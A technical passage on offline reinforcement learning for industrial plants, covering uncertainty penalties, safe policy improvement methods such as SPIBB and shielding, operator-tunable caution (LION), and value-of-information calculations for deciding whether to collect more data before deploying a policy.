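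Schneegass and colleagues warn against subtracting uncertainty inside the iteration, because the resulting Q-function mixes rewards with uncertainties and no longer gives the policy's expected return. Their joint iteration therefore keeps Q and σ separate. An engineer who uses a penalised neural method should re-evaluate the finished policy without the penalty rather than read the learned Q-values as guaranteed performance.

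### How sensitive the results are to the penalty

Swazinna and colleagues tested several methods on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with typical difficulties of industrial control such as delayed rewards and unobserved variables. Each of its 16 data sets contains 100,000 steps. When they trained MOPO separately for a range of penalty weights, a small change in the weight often led to very different behaviour.

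Standard settings were no safer. Rewards in this benchmark are negative, so values closer to zero are better. CQL was the best earlier method on one data set, but it scored −292 on another where three competing methods scored between −110 and −130. WSBC, which was among the best methods on many of the data sets, scored −243 on one where the original controller scored −75.

Published results often don't show this sensitivity. According to Jackson and colleagues, many studies report performance after extensive tuning with trial runs, although the methods are supposed to learn from recorded data alone. To measure the effect of this tuning, they trained 20 policies per method with randomly drawn settings. They then repeatedly selected eight of these policies and simulated an engineer trying to find the best one with a limited number of trial runs.

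No method was consistently best across the nine data sets. Outside the simulated walking and running tasks, MOPO and two other model-based methods never ranked above sixth of ten and failed to beat plain imitation of the recorded actions, however many trial runs the engineer had. Their designers had originally tested them only on simulated robots of the kind used in those walking and running tasks.

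On one task, a few more trial runs made the selection worse. Jackson and colleagues traced this to "distractor policies", which perform poorly on average but occasionally score higher than any run of the good policies. Suppose four good policies always return 10, while four distractors return 12 or 4 with equal probability. After one run of each, there is a 94% chance that a distractor has the highest score. An engineer who uses a few plant runs to choose a penalty weight should repeat the runs of the leading candidates before deciding.

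### Recent attempts to set caution without trials

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to choose all settings from the log. Their method, SOReL, trains an ensemble of plant models, then calculates the error of the ensemble's average prediction on recorded data and the disagreement between the models. It chooses model settings that make the sum of the error and the disagreement small while keeping the two roughly equal. If the error is much larger than the disagreement, the models agree with one another but are wrong, and any penalty based on their disagreement will be too small.

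SOReL then simulates each candidate policy in the ensemble and picks the settings with the highest median return. A companion method, TOReL, uses the same procedure to tune other algorithms. Fellows and colleagues report that, in simulations, SOReL's value estimates had less than a quarter of the average error of fitted Q-evaluation, and TOReL matched or outperformed selection by off-policy evaluation.

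The balance between error and disagreement is a useful check, but it is incomplete where the border effect arises. The engineer can measure prediction error only where the log has data and must rely elsewhere on the models' disagreement, but the models may agree by accident. Fellows and colleagues collected data sets with broad coverage for the SOReL experiments, which few plants can provide. Picking the highest median return also reintroduces the optimizer's curse, and a median is not a lower bound. Fellows and colleagues mention lower quantiles as a more conservative alternative, but the engineer must then decide which quantile to use.

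Their theory gives an upper limit on the loss compared with the best possible policy:

$$\text{loss}\le2R_{\max}\sup_\pi\sqrt{1-\exp\left(-\frac{I_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right)}.$$

Here R_max is the largest possible loss, and I is the average information lost by describing the true plant with the learned models. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is below R_max only if I is below 0.003 for every policy. The formula justifies reducing I as far as possible, but it will rarely give a guarantee engineers could use.

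Another approach is to use one setting everywhere, as *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* does by setting its pessimism weight to 1 in all test environments. This avoids tuning, but a value that suits a set of benchmark tasks may be wrong for a particular plant. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) supports this doubt. It found that tuning can change how methods rank, and that rankings transfer poorly between data from different kinds of expert, such as humans and scripted controllers. A ranking based on scripted data may therefore not hold for an engineer whose log comes from human operators.

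The right amount of caution can also depend on what happens after deployment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selected an optimistic and a pessimistic policy before revealing the task, then let each continue learning for 100,000 steps. In all four settings, the pessimistic policy did better if the task stayed the same, and the optimistic one did better if the task was new. This shows that the log alone is not enough to determine the best trade-off if conditions may change. The result does not support deploying an optimistic policy that will stay fixed, because these policies kept learning on the running system.

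### Letting the operator adjust the policy

Swazinna and colleagues, who work at Siemens, leave the decision to the operator. Their algorithm, LION, trains a single network that receives the sensor readings and a number λ between 0 and 1. During training, λ varies at random, and the network learns to maximise

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\left[\lambda\,e(s_t,a_t)-(1-\lambda)\,p(a_t)\right],$$

where e is the lowest reward predicted by an ensemble of plant models, and p is the squared distance between the chosen action and what the existing controller would have done. At λ = 0, the policy imitates the existing controller. At λ = 1, it only pursues the predicted reward. The operator can change λ while the plant is running, without retraining.

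Training one network for all values of λ makes its behaviour change smoothly with λ. On most of the Industrial Benchmark data sets, performance rose to a single peak as λ increased and then fell. At the best λ, LION matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 of the 16 data sets. Finding that λ again required measuring performance, but an operator can search step by step, starting at 0 and raising λ by 0.05 until performance drops. Swazinna and colleagues report this procedure for three data sets. It stopped at λ = 0.2, 0.35 and 1.0, so no fixed value would have suited all three. The returns were −70.8, −58.9 and −102.4, compared with −87.8, −72.4 and −107.2 when they adjusted MOPO's penalty in the same way.

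On a real plant, noise makes the stopping rule less reliable. Suppose each step improves the expected return by 0.1, while single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the operator averages 25 runs per setting, there is a 36% chance that the first improvement looks like a drop and ends the search. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 540 runs per setting. Rare failures may not show up in the average, so someone still has to check the chosen λ against the failure limit. λ measures the distance from familiar behaviour, not the uncertainty of the return, so it doesn't guarantee any level of performance.

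Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2023), in *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL*, automated the search and compared seven strategies on 19 data sets. Stopping at the first drop below the previous result rarely did worse than the original controller, but it gave the lowest final returns. A more tolerant rule stops only when performance falls below the original controller's and then uses the best λ found so far. It was almost as safe, and its final returns came close to the highest, but it needs many evaluations. When evaluations were limited, a method that spreads its trials across the whole range of λ in advance did best. This method tries bold settings on the plant before anyone knows whether cautious ones work, so it only suits systems where a bad run does little harm.

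## Changing the existing controller only where the data support it

LION's operator sets one λ for the whole plant, although the log may contain thousands of records of one action and three of another. Methods for safe policy improvement instead change the existing controller's behaviour only where the log has enough records of the alternative action. Some of these methods are proven to produce a policy that is unlikely to be much worse than the old one.

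### A guarantee relative to the existing controller

Let ρ(π) be a policy's expected return on the real plant and π_b the existing controller. A method provides safe policy improvement if the policy π that it computes satisfies

$$\Pr\left[\rho(\pi)\ge\rho(\pi_b)-\zeta\right]\ge1-\delta.$$

The slack ζ is the loss the engineer is prepared to accept. Despite the name, a policy can meet this condition without improving on the existing controller. If ζ is 1, a policy that is 0.9 worse still counts as safe.

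The certain-optimal policy has the highest lower bound on its own return, but it may still be worse than the existing controller. Suppose a short log leaves the existing controller's return uncertain, at 10 ± 1. Policy A differs from it only in a few well-tested states, which increases the return by 0.5 ± 0.1. Policy B runs the plant in a different operating range and has a return of 9 ± 0.2. At ξ = 2, A's bound is 8.49 and B's is 8.60, so B has the better guaranteed performance. But A is almost certainly better than the existing controller, while B is worse with a probability of about 84%. Most of the uncertainty about A also affects the existing controller, so it cancels when the engineer compares the two.

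In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) look for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose return is at most ζ below the existing controller's in every plausible model. Finding this policy exactly is NP-hard, so their algorithm, SPIBB, searches a smaller set of policies that are easy to compare with the existing controller.

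### Counting, copying and optimising

SPIBB needs the log, the existing controller's action probabilities and a threshold N. It has five steps:

1. Count how often the log contains each action in each state.
2. Mark every state-action pair with a count below N.
3. Give each marked action the same probability as under the existing controller.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest Q-value in the estimated model.
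5. Recompute the Q-function for the new policy and return to step 3 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose a turbine has three burner settings in some state, and the threshold is 20. The table shows the existing controller's probabilities, the counts from 100 visits and the estimated Q-values.

| Setting | Existing controller | Count | Estimated Q | SPIBB's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 70 | 10.0 | 0% |
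| Lean | 20% | 22 | 10.4 | 90% |
| Very lean | 10% | 8 | 11.5 | 10% |

Ordinary learning would always choose the very lean setting. SPIBB keeps that setting's probability at 10%, because eight observations are too few to justify changing it, and moves the other 90% to the lean setting. If the true value of the very lean setting is only 8.0, ordinary learning lowers the value of this decision from 9.88 to 8.0, while SPIBB raises it to 10.16. SPIBB's gain over the existing controller is 0.7 × (10.4 − 10.0) = 0.28 whatever the value of the very lean setting, since both use that setting equally often.

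Laroche and his co-authors also tested a variant that can lower the probability of a marked action but not raise it. If the eight observations had given the very lean setting a value of 8.0, the variant would have dropped it. The variant has no safety guarantee, because the low value could be bad luck, but it did better than the original in most of their experiments.

### The guarantee and the data it needs

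The theorem for the original algorithm says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true improvement is at least the improvement in the estimated model minus a margin of

$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}.$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible absolute value of the return. The log does not have to cover every action well. The engineer chooses N, and a higher N makes the margin smaller but lets the algorithm change fewer actions.

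*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to the canoeist above the waterfall, with 25 positions, five actions and γ = 0.95. The existing controller scores about 30 and the best policy 43, and the paper uses a margin of 8. At 95% confidence, the formula requires about 2.07 million observations of an action in a state before SPIBB may change that action's probability in that state. (The paper gives 1.83 million, which corresponds to δ = 0.95, or 5% confidence.) A plant that makes one decision a minute would need almost four years in the same state, always taking the same action, to collect that many observations.

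A threshold of 7 gave the best results on this problem, but the margin is then about 4,350, and every return lies between 0 and 80. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at thresholds that engineers can use, and the evidence for SPIBB comes from experiments.

### Gridworld and random models

In the first experiment by Laroche and colleagues, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one. It moves in the intended direction 75% of the time, sideways 20% and backwards 5%. The existing controller scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The researchers generated 100,000 logs, used every method to train a policy on each log, and computed the average score of all the policies and of the worst 1%.

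Ordinary learning improved on the existing controller on average, but it often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large logs. The cause was again lucky outcomes of actions the existing controller had rarely taken. With logs from a controller that moved at random, ordinary learning became safe at 100 runs.

The worst 1% of SPIBB's results stayed at or above the existing controller's level, with a slight exception for low thresholds on logs of ten runs. At a threshold of 20, SPIBB was safe and still came close to the optimum on large logs. A robust method that maximised worst-case return did worse than ordinary learning. Its policy kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, and the agent never went to the goal. This policy has a higher lower bound on its return than the alternatives, but it would be a poor replacement for a working controller.

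RaMDP subtracts κ/√n from the reward of an action with n observations. At κ = 0.003, it matched the best SPIBB variant on average. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 it also stayed in the middle of the grid. Even at the best setting, it produced some very bad policies from small logs despite its good average.

The second experiment used randomly generated models with 50 states and four actions, and existing controllers of different quality. When the existing controller was 90% of the way from random to optimal performance, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of cases. However, Laroche and colleagues still count a policy as safe if it loses half the remaining gap to the optimum, which would put it at 85% here, and an engineer who requires the new policy to be no worse than the existing controller would reject it.

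### Limiting change in proportion to uncertainty

With a threshold of 20, SPIBB may change an action with 20 observations completely and one with 19 not at all. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget ε for each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\left|\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

The error e(s,a) falls with the square root of the count, so changing the probability of a rare action uses more of the budget. The faster algorithm, Approx-Soft-SPIBB, moves probability from the action with the lowest Q-value to the action with the largest gain per unit of error, until it has used up the budget.

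In the burner example, suppose e is 1/√n and the budget is 0.1. Moving probability from the normal to the very lean setting uses 0.47 of the budget per unit, so the soft version can move 21 percentage points. If the very lean setting is actually worth 8.0, the soft version loses 0.42, ordinary learning loses 1.88, and SPIBB gains 0.28. The soft version can therefore act on promising but limited evidence, and the budget limits the loss if that evidence is wrong.

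Nadjahi and her co-authors presented a proof that this is safe. The proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast along a run, meaning that the average error at the next state and action is less than 1/γ times the present one. Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in a very simple system, in which one action leads to each of n final states with equal probability. The log's visits to the first state are divided among the n final states, so the average error there is at least √n times as large. At γ = 0.95 the assumption allows a factor of 1.05, but with only two final states the factor is at least 1.41. On random models of the kind used above, Scholl and colleagues found no case in which the assumption held everywhere once γ exceeded 0.6.

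The refutation removes the guarantee but does not show that the algorithm performs badly. Scholl and colleagues repaired the algorithm by requiring that, in every state, the actions the new policy chooses have at least as high an average recorded return as those of the existing controller. The loss is then at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where G_max bounds the absolute return of a run. The proof requires independent returns for each state and action, but returns from overlapping stretches of one long run are not independent.

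### Restricting the policy or penalising its value

Scholl and colleagues compared methods that restrict the policy, such as SPIBB, with methods that lower the value of uncertain actions, such as RaMDP and DUIPI (the variance-only approximation to uncertainty propagation). They trained 10,000 policies per method on random models and on the canoeist problem. The original DUIPI sometimes chose actions that were not in the log, because the prior gave them plausible outcomes. Ruling out such actions wherever possible greatly improved its results, so the comparison uses this version.

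The penalising methods performed better on average, especially with large logs. In the worst 1% of cases, the restricting methods did better when data were scarce, but DUIPI overtook them on the random models as the logs grew. DUIPI did poorly on the canoeist problem, which Scholl and colleagues attribute to trouble estimating the variance. The best restricting method on both problems was a soft version that counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. This version has no safety proof. The two original SPIBB algorithms performed worst among the restricting methods.

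These rankings apply to settings chosen for performance on the true systems. DUIPI did best with ξ = 0.1 on the random models and ξ = 0.5 for the canoeist, or confidence levels of 54% and 69%. The soft methods did best with δ = 1, a nominal confidence of zero. An engineer who needs a guarantee would have to use other settings, so Scholl and colleagues reran the canoeist problem with bounds meant to hold in at least 99% of cases. The existing controller now scored 29.5. The table gives the average score of the worst 1% of policies. One of the two corrected soft versions computes the error from the count alone, and the other also uses the variance of the returns.

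| Recorded steps | Corrected soft version, count only | Corrected soft version, with variance | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The corrected soft versions guarantee a score of only 21.5 in every row, because the researchers fixed the permitted loss at 8 in advance. For comparison, a canoeist who paddles at random scores 20.7. DUIPI's bound reaches the existing controller's score at 100,000 steps, or 800 for each combination of position and action, and clearly supports the new policy at 500,000 steps.

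All the bounds held in every run, even though DUIPI ignores covariances. But turbulence keeps moving the boat to new positions, so this is weak evidence that the bounds would hold for a turbine that stays at one operating point.

### When the existing controller is a group of people

SPIBB copies action probabilities, but human operators cannot supply them. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the log as the share of visits to a state in which the operators took each action. This adds another margin to the guarantee, and it depends on the number N_r of recorded runs:

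$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N_r}}.$$

R_max is the largest absolute reward, and using the estimate adds 2δ′ to the probability of error. For a random model with 50 states and four actions, the margin after 2,000 runs is 15.7 at δ′ = 0.025, although the returns lie between 0 and 1. Simão and his co-authors also applied the theorem to the soft version, but that guarantee depended on the proof that Scholl and colleagues refuted.

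The experiments are more encouraging. In a simulated helicopter task, the researchers trained neural versions of the methods on 1,000 logs of each size. The existing controller scored 2.27 on average. The "estimated" rows use a neural network trained to imitate that controller.

| Method | Better than existing, 3,000 steps | Score at 1% quantile | Better than existing, 10,000 steps | Score at 1% quantile |
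|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, controller known | 92.8% | 1.90 | 99.2% | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, controller estimated | 58.2% | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.15 |
| Soft version, controller known | 99.0% | 2.31 | 100% | 2.82 |
| Soft version, controller estimated | 76.0% | 1.71 | 99.6% | 2.47 |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | −0.99 | 87.6% | 0.23 |
| Ordinary learning (Double-DQN) | 0.1% | −1.00 | 7.6% | −1.00 |

With 10,000 steps, estimating the existing controller does little harm. With 3,000 steps, a quarter to two fifths of the policies are no better than the existing controller. The imitation of it scored only 1.47 with that much data, so SPIBB was falling back on a controller much worse than the one that produced the log.

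The recorded controller in this task used only information that the log contains. Operators may also use information that is missing from the log, and then even a perfect copy of their recorded behaviour can perform worse than they do. In the earlier turbine example, the operators could hear whether the burner was fouled, and their performance is worth 10.35. A policy that runs lean equally often but without hearing the burner is worth 9.69, which is less than always holding the fuel setting. SPIBB with an estimated controller would start from this copy, and the copy's value estimated from the log would be 10.35.

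### Shielding the fallback

SPIBB assumes that the existing controller is safe to fall back on. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) drop that assumption by adding a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions. The engineer must specify which states are unsafe, which states are targets, and which transitions are possible.

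The method computes an interval for the probability of each transition, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence. For each action in each state, it then calculates the chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest choices afterwards. The shield removes every action whose chance exceeds a limit θ. If the existing controller used a removed action, the shield divides that action's probability equally among the remaining ones. SPIBB then improves this filtered controller instead of the original one.

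Galesloot and his co-authors tested the shield with SPIBB and DUIPI on four simulated problems, with 1,000 logs for each setting. The shield mostly improved both the average performance and that of the worst 1% of policies. The gains were largest with small logs and shrank as the logs grew. In the largest problem, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded policies scored better than the average unshielded policy at every log size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies from small logs never reached the goal but hardly ever fell into a hole.

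Part of this advantage probably comes from the engineer's list of unsafe states and possible transitions, which the unshielded methods do not use. In a model with 500 possible transitions, an action with seven observations gets intervals of ±0.81 around its estimated probabilities. With intervals this wide, the log provides almost no information about the action, so the shield relies on the list. Narrowing the intervals to ±0.05 takes about 1,840 observations of the action. When no action in a state meets the limit, the researchers allow those closest to it, and the guarantee no longer applies in that state.

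The limit θ also does not cap the risk of a whole run. The calculation for each action assumes the safest behaviour from the next step on, but the policy can take another risky action at that step. If each of 100 steps carries a separate 1% chance of a trip, every step can meet a 1% limit while the run has a 63% chance of failing.

### Hi-CoLA and flexible bus routes

Another way to stay close to the existing controller is to maximise a lower bound computed from its log. *Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this for buses that follow a fixed route but may detour for passengers who request it. The control policy decides at certain stops whether to detour.

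Hi-CoLA makes many copies of the existing policy, each with small random changes to its parameters, and discards those whose action probabilities differ too much from the original's. For each remaining policy, it computes a 90% lower bound from the log, using importance sampling with truncated weights. It trains a neural network to predict this bound from a policy's parameters, then adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises the predicted bound until the policy reaches the permitted distance from the original. The operator deploys the result, records new data and repeats the procedure.

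In a simulation with five fixed and four flexible stops, the starting controller averaged 57.1 passengers an hour in the worst 5% of results. Hi-CoLA raised this to 63.5. Conservative Q-learning came second with 62.0, and Daedalus, an earlier algorithm that also seeks improvement with high confidence, reached 57.5. Performance also rose steadily during training in a traffic simulation of a real Chicago route, where a detour adds about six minutes. No bus has yet run under the policy.

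The 90% is not the final policy's chance of meeting its bound, because searching for the highest predicted bound reintroduces the selection effect. An engineer could recompute the bound for the finished policy on held-out runs, but if each update has up to a 10% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in five updates could still reach 50%.

### Poor controllers, changed plants and untried actions

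A guarantee of doing no worse than the existing controller is of little use if that controller is poor. In the random models, when the existing controller's performance was only 10% of the way from random to optimal, ordinary learning and RaMDP were safer than SPIBB and performed better on average. SPIBB was too cautious when the logs were small. Such a controller is easy to improve on, and copying it preserves its mistakes.

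Hi-CoLA depended less on its starting controller. When Kang and colleagues replaced that controller with one that decided on detours by tossing a coin, the starting controller's worst-5% result fell to 53.6 passengers an hour, but Hi-CoLA still reached 63.4. Conservative Q-learning dropped from 62.0 to 55.7. Implicit Q-learning, a method that learns only from actions in the log, stayed at about 61, which Kang and colleagues suggest was because the coin tosses added more varied actions to the log.

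All of these methods treat old and new records as equally relevant. Suppose the log contains 45 observations of a burner setting, 40 of them from before a compressor overhaul. The count passes a threshold of 20, but only five observations describe the plant as it is now. The engineer can restart the count after every known change, which leaves a smaller log, but a gradual change such as wear gives no clear date for restarting. Laroche and colleagues varied the noise in a helicopter simulation, and SPIBB improved on the existing controller even when the noise was strong. However, each log came from the same conditions in which the policy later ran, so the experiment does not show what happens when the plant changes after recording.

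SPIBB cannot find improvements that depend on untried actions. If the existing controller always takes the same action in a state, every alternative has a count of zero, and SPIBB leaves the controller unchanged in that state. Scholl and colleagues avoided this in the canoeist problem by making the recorded controller act at random in a tenth of its steps. Suppose a plant visits a state 100 times a day, and its controller takes one of four untried actions at random in 1% of those visits. Each action then occurs about once every four days, so reaching a threshold count of 20 takes about 80 days.

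## Deciding whether to gather more data or deploy a cautious policy

Eighty days of occasional random actions may lose little compared with what a better policy would gain, or may lose more than it would ever recover. Schneegass and colleagues recommend more observations if the guaranteed value is too low, and the certain-optimal policy if exploration is expensive and the system so critical that it has to meet the requirement. They do not say when exploration becomes too expensive. To decide, the engineer has to estimate the improvement in the decision that more data would bring, and compare it with the expense of collecting that data.

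### A better average or a better guarantee

The earlier plant, which either keeps running and earns 1 or trips and ends the run, illustrates the calculation. Action A succeeded in 45 of 50 trials, which gave a value of 4.74 with a standard deviation of 1.19 and a bound of 2.36 at ξ = 2. Suppose the existing controller always takes action B, which succeeded in 4,350 of 5,000 trials. Its success rate of 0.87 gives a value of 4.01 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so its bound is 3.81, which is higher than A's even though its value is lower.

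A's standard deviation has to fall to 0.465 for its bound to reach B's. This takes about 321 trials in all, or 271 more, if A's observed success rate stays at 0.9. But A needs at least 244 successes in those 271 trials, and a plant with a true success rate of exactly 0.9 achieves that only about 54% of the time. The engineer should plan for about 700 more trials to give such a plant a 90% chance of passing.

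The engineer could also deploy A now. The estimated advantage of A over B is 0.73, and the standard deviation of the difference is 1.19. Under a normal approximation, A has about a 27% chance of being worse than B. By the earlier criterion L/(L + G), deploying A is worthwhile if the loss from running an inferior policy is at most 2.7 times the gain forgone by rejecting a good one.

### The value of information

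The value of information is the expected increase in return from deciding with the information instead of without it, so information that cannot change the decision has no value, even if it narrows the intervals. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) takes this definition from Howard and stresses that it concerns the change in achievable return, not the return of the current policy.

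Suppose that an engineer who would otherwise deploy A could learn the true success rates. With a probability of 73%, A turns out to be better and nothing changes. Otherwise the engineer switches to B and gains the difference. With d for A's estimated advantage, s for its standard deviation, and φ and Φ for the density and distribution function of the standard normal, the average gain is

$$s\,\varphi(d/s)-d\,\Phi(-d/s)=1.19\times0.331-0.73\times0.271\approx0.20$$

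per run. An engineer who would otherwise keep B gains about 0.92, because perfect knowledge also brings A's estimated advantage of 0.73. That part of the gain needs no new data, though. The engineer could have it today by choosing the action with the higher average, so 0.73 per run is what the insistence on a guarantee costs.

These figures depend on the normal approximation and the prior. If we use the uniform prior for A and treat B's success rate as known, the exact probability that A is worse is 33%. Perfect knowledge is still worth 0.20 to someone who would choose A, but only 0.73 to someone who would choose B.

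Real trials give imperfect knowledge. After m more trials of A, the estimate will have moved by an amount with a standard deviation of about

$$1.19\sqrt{\frac{m}{50+m}},$$

and this number takes the place of s in the formula. For an engineer who chooses by average, ten trials are worth 0.014 per run, 50 trials 0.09, 100 trials 0.13 and 271 trials 0.16. Even 1,000 trials are worth only 0.19, since nothing can exceed the value of perfect knowledge.

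### Where the choice flips

*The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (2026), which deals with a firm that buys data to set its prices, defines the net gain as the expected revenue with the data, minus the expected revenue of the alternative, minus the extra cost of the data. Money already spent on existing data does not count, so the cost of the plant's first 50 trials should not affect whether to run the next 50.

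The engineer pays for the trials once but gains from them in every future run, so the number of future runs matters as much as the cost of the trials. The table assumes that a trial costs 0.5 more than a step of ordinary operation, for supervision and measurement. For each number of future runs, it lists the number of trials with the highest expected gain after costs, and the size of that gain. It does this for two engineers. One chooses the policy with the better average and would deploy A without more trials. The other deploys A only if its bound exceeds B's, and would keep B without more trials.

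| Future runs | Choosing by average: trials | Gain after costs | Choosing by guarantee: trials | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 12 |
| 500 | 55 | 20 | 190 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 77 | 275 | 660 |
| 5,000 | 270 | 690 | 625 | 4,070 |

The engineer who chooses by average should deploy A without further trials if the plant has fewer than about 250 runs left. The engineer who needs the guarantee should keep B without further trials if fewer than about 70 runs are left. Both limits are proportional to the cost of a trial, so if each trial cost 5 instead of 0.5, they would rise to about 2,500 and 700 runs.

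The two engineers, with the same plant and log, can reach opposite conclusions at 100 runs. The trials are worth more to the second engineer, mainly because the results can allow that engineer to use an action that already looks better.

### Gathering data without lowering the guarantee

A cautious policy can also gather data. A policy that takes A in a small share of steps has a slightly higher average than B alone, and the errors in the two success rates partly cancel because they are independent. The bound is highest, at 3.83, when the policy takes A in about 5% of steps. At 10%, it is still 3.81, the same as for B alone.

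An engineer who can accept random choices could therefore collect the 271 trials without weakening the guarantee. At a 10% rate, this takes about 2,700 steps, or some 340 runs. The drawback is the delay, since a plant with 500 runs left would use the mixture for most of them. The calculation also assumes that a trip does no harm beyond the lost rewards. If A can trip the plant and crack a blade, the bound is meaningful only if the reward includes that damage.

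### When to stop

The usual stopping rule, which *Revelation Control* (2026) calls classical, is to continue as long as the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost of obtaining it. This rule fails for action A when applied to one trial at a time. If the next trial ends in a trip, A's success rate falls to 45/51 and its value to 4.29, which is still above B's 4.01. Since no result of a single trial can change the choice by average, a single trial has zero value, and the rule ends the test before the first trial. Two trips in a row would change the choice, so the engineer has to compare the cost of whole batches of trials with their value.

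Perfect knowledge also provides a quick way to rule out more trials. If its value is less than the cost of the smallest useful batch, no real trial is worth running. Suppose that 40 of the next 50 trials of A succeed. A's total is then 85 out of 100, its value is 3.62, and B now has the higher value. Perfect knowledge is now worth about 0.11 per run, or about 22 over the 200 runs left. Another 50 trials at 0.5 each would cost 25, so the engineer should certainly not order them.

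If the prior is right, the engineer's posterior probabilities remain valid even when the engineer stops because more data are no longer worth collecting. A frequentist acceptance test, however, needs either fresh data or a method that allows repeated checks, such as the betting test for trial runs.

### Exploring with a negative certainty weight

Choosing whether to try A or B was easy because only A was poorly known. A plant with hundreds of states has thousands of possible trials, most of them useless. One way to choose among them is to make ξ negative, so that the score Q − ξσ adds uncertainty instead of subtracting it. This favours actions that may be very good and have few records. At ξ = −2, A scores 4.74 + 2.37 = 7.11 and B scores 4.21. The algorithm tries A until the data either confirm its value or bring its score below B's.

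*Uncertainty Propagation for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Hans and Udluft, 2010) tested this on two problems. RiverSwim has six states in a row. Swimming left with the current always succeeds and earns 5 at the left end. Swimming right usually leaves the swimmer in place, and only persistent attempts reach the right end, where the reward is 10,000. Trap is the maze from the self-assessment experiments, with 1 point for each delivered flag and −10 for entering the trap.

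The table gives the total reward over 5,000 steps, including the steps spent on exploration. R-Max and MBIE-EB are established exploration methods. R-Max assigns the highest possible value to any action with too few observations, while MBIE-EB adds a bonus inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

| Method | RiverSwim (millions) | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| R-Max | 3.02 | 469 |
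| MBIE-EB | 3.13 | 558 |
| Full covariance matrix, negative ξ | 2.59 | 521 |
| DUIPI, negative ξ | 0.62 | 554 |
| DUIPI-QM, negative ξ | 3.16 | 565 |

DUIPI, which drops all covariances, fails on RiverSwim because it underestimates the uncertainty. The large uncertainty at the right end does not carry over to the states further left. If the swimmer has not found the large reward after a few attempts, the algorithm keeps collecting 5 points at the left end. If each run either found the large reward early or never did, an average of 0.62 million would mean that about one run in five found it.

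The variant DUIPI-QM adds the weighted uncertainty to the Q-values at every iteration, and the Bellman equation then propagates it through the states. This repairs the exploration, but the resulting Q-values no longer estimate the policy's return, so an engineer can use them only to choose trials, not to accept a policy. The uncertainties also compound, and with γ = 0.95 the calculation stays finite only if the weight's absolute value is below 0.05.

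Hans and Udluft expect the full covariance matrix to do best in general, though their results do not yet support this. They attribute its lower scores to peculiarities of the two problems. The full matrix took seven minutes for 5,000 steps of RiverSwim, compared with 14 seconds for the approximations. On Trap, the differences between DUIPI, DUIPI-QM and MBIE-EB are within sampling error.

All the scores in the table use the best parameters found for each method and problem. For DUIPI these were ξ = −2 on RiverSwim and ξ = −0.1 on Trap, a factor of 20 apart. A weight too close to zero makes the agent settle early on a poor policy, and a weight too far below zero makes it explore for too long. In sample runs on Trap, DUIPI with ξ = −0.1 stopped seeking out the trap state in under 300 steps, but with ξ = −1 it was still entering the trap after 1,000. On a real plant, every such visit would be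 a shutdown, so a badly chosen weight could cause extra shutdowns as well as wasted time.

When exploration ends, the engineer can set ξ to a positive value and compute the certain-optimal policy from the same data with the same program.

### Designing trials for the final decision

Negative ξ tries to earn rewards while it learns. An engineer with a fixed test period often cares only about choosing the right policy at its end. Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019), in *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method called Q-OCBA for this purpose. In every state, it compares the best action a* with each alternative a by the ratio

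$$h(s,a)=\frac{\left[Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a)\right]^2}{\mathrm{Var}\left[\hat Q(s,a^*)-\hat Q(s,a)\right]}.$$

A small ratio means the data provide little basis for distinguishing the two actions. The method distributes the trials to make the smallest ratio as large as possible. Because an engineer cannot put a plant into any state at will, the method considers only visit frequencies that some policy can produce.

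For A and B, the ratio is 0.37. Another 1,000 trials of B would leave it almost unchanged, while 271 trials of A would raise it to about 2.3 if the estimates stayed the same. An engineer who runs the existing controller for another year to gather more data may therefore collect data that doesn't help.

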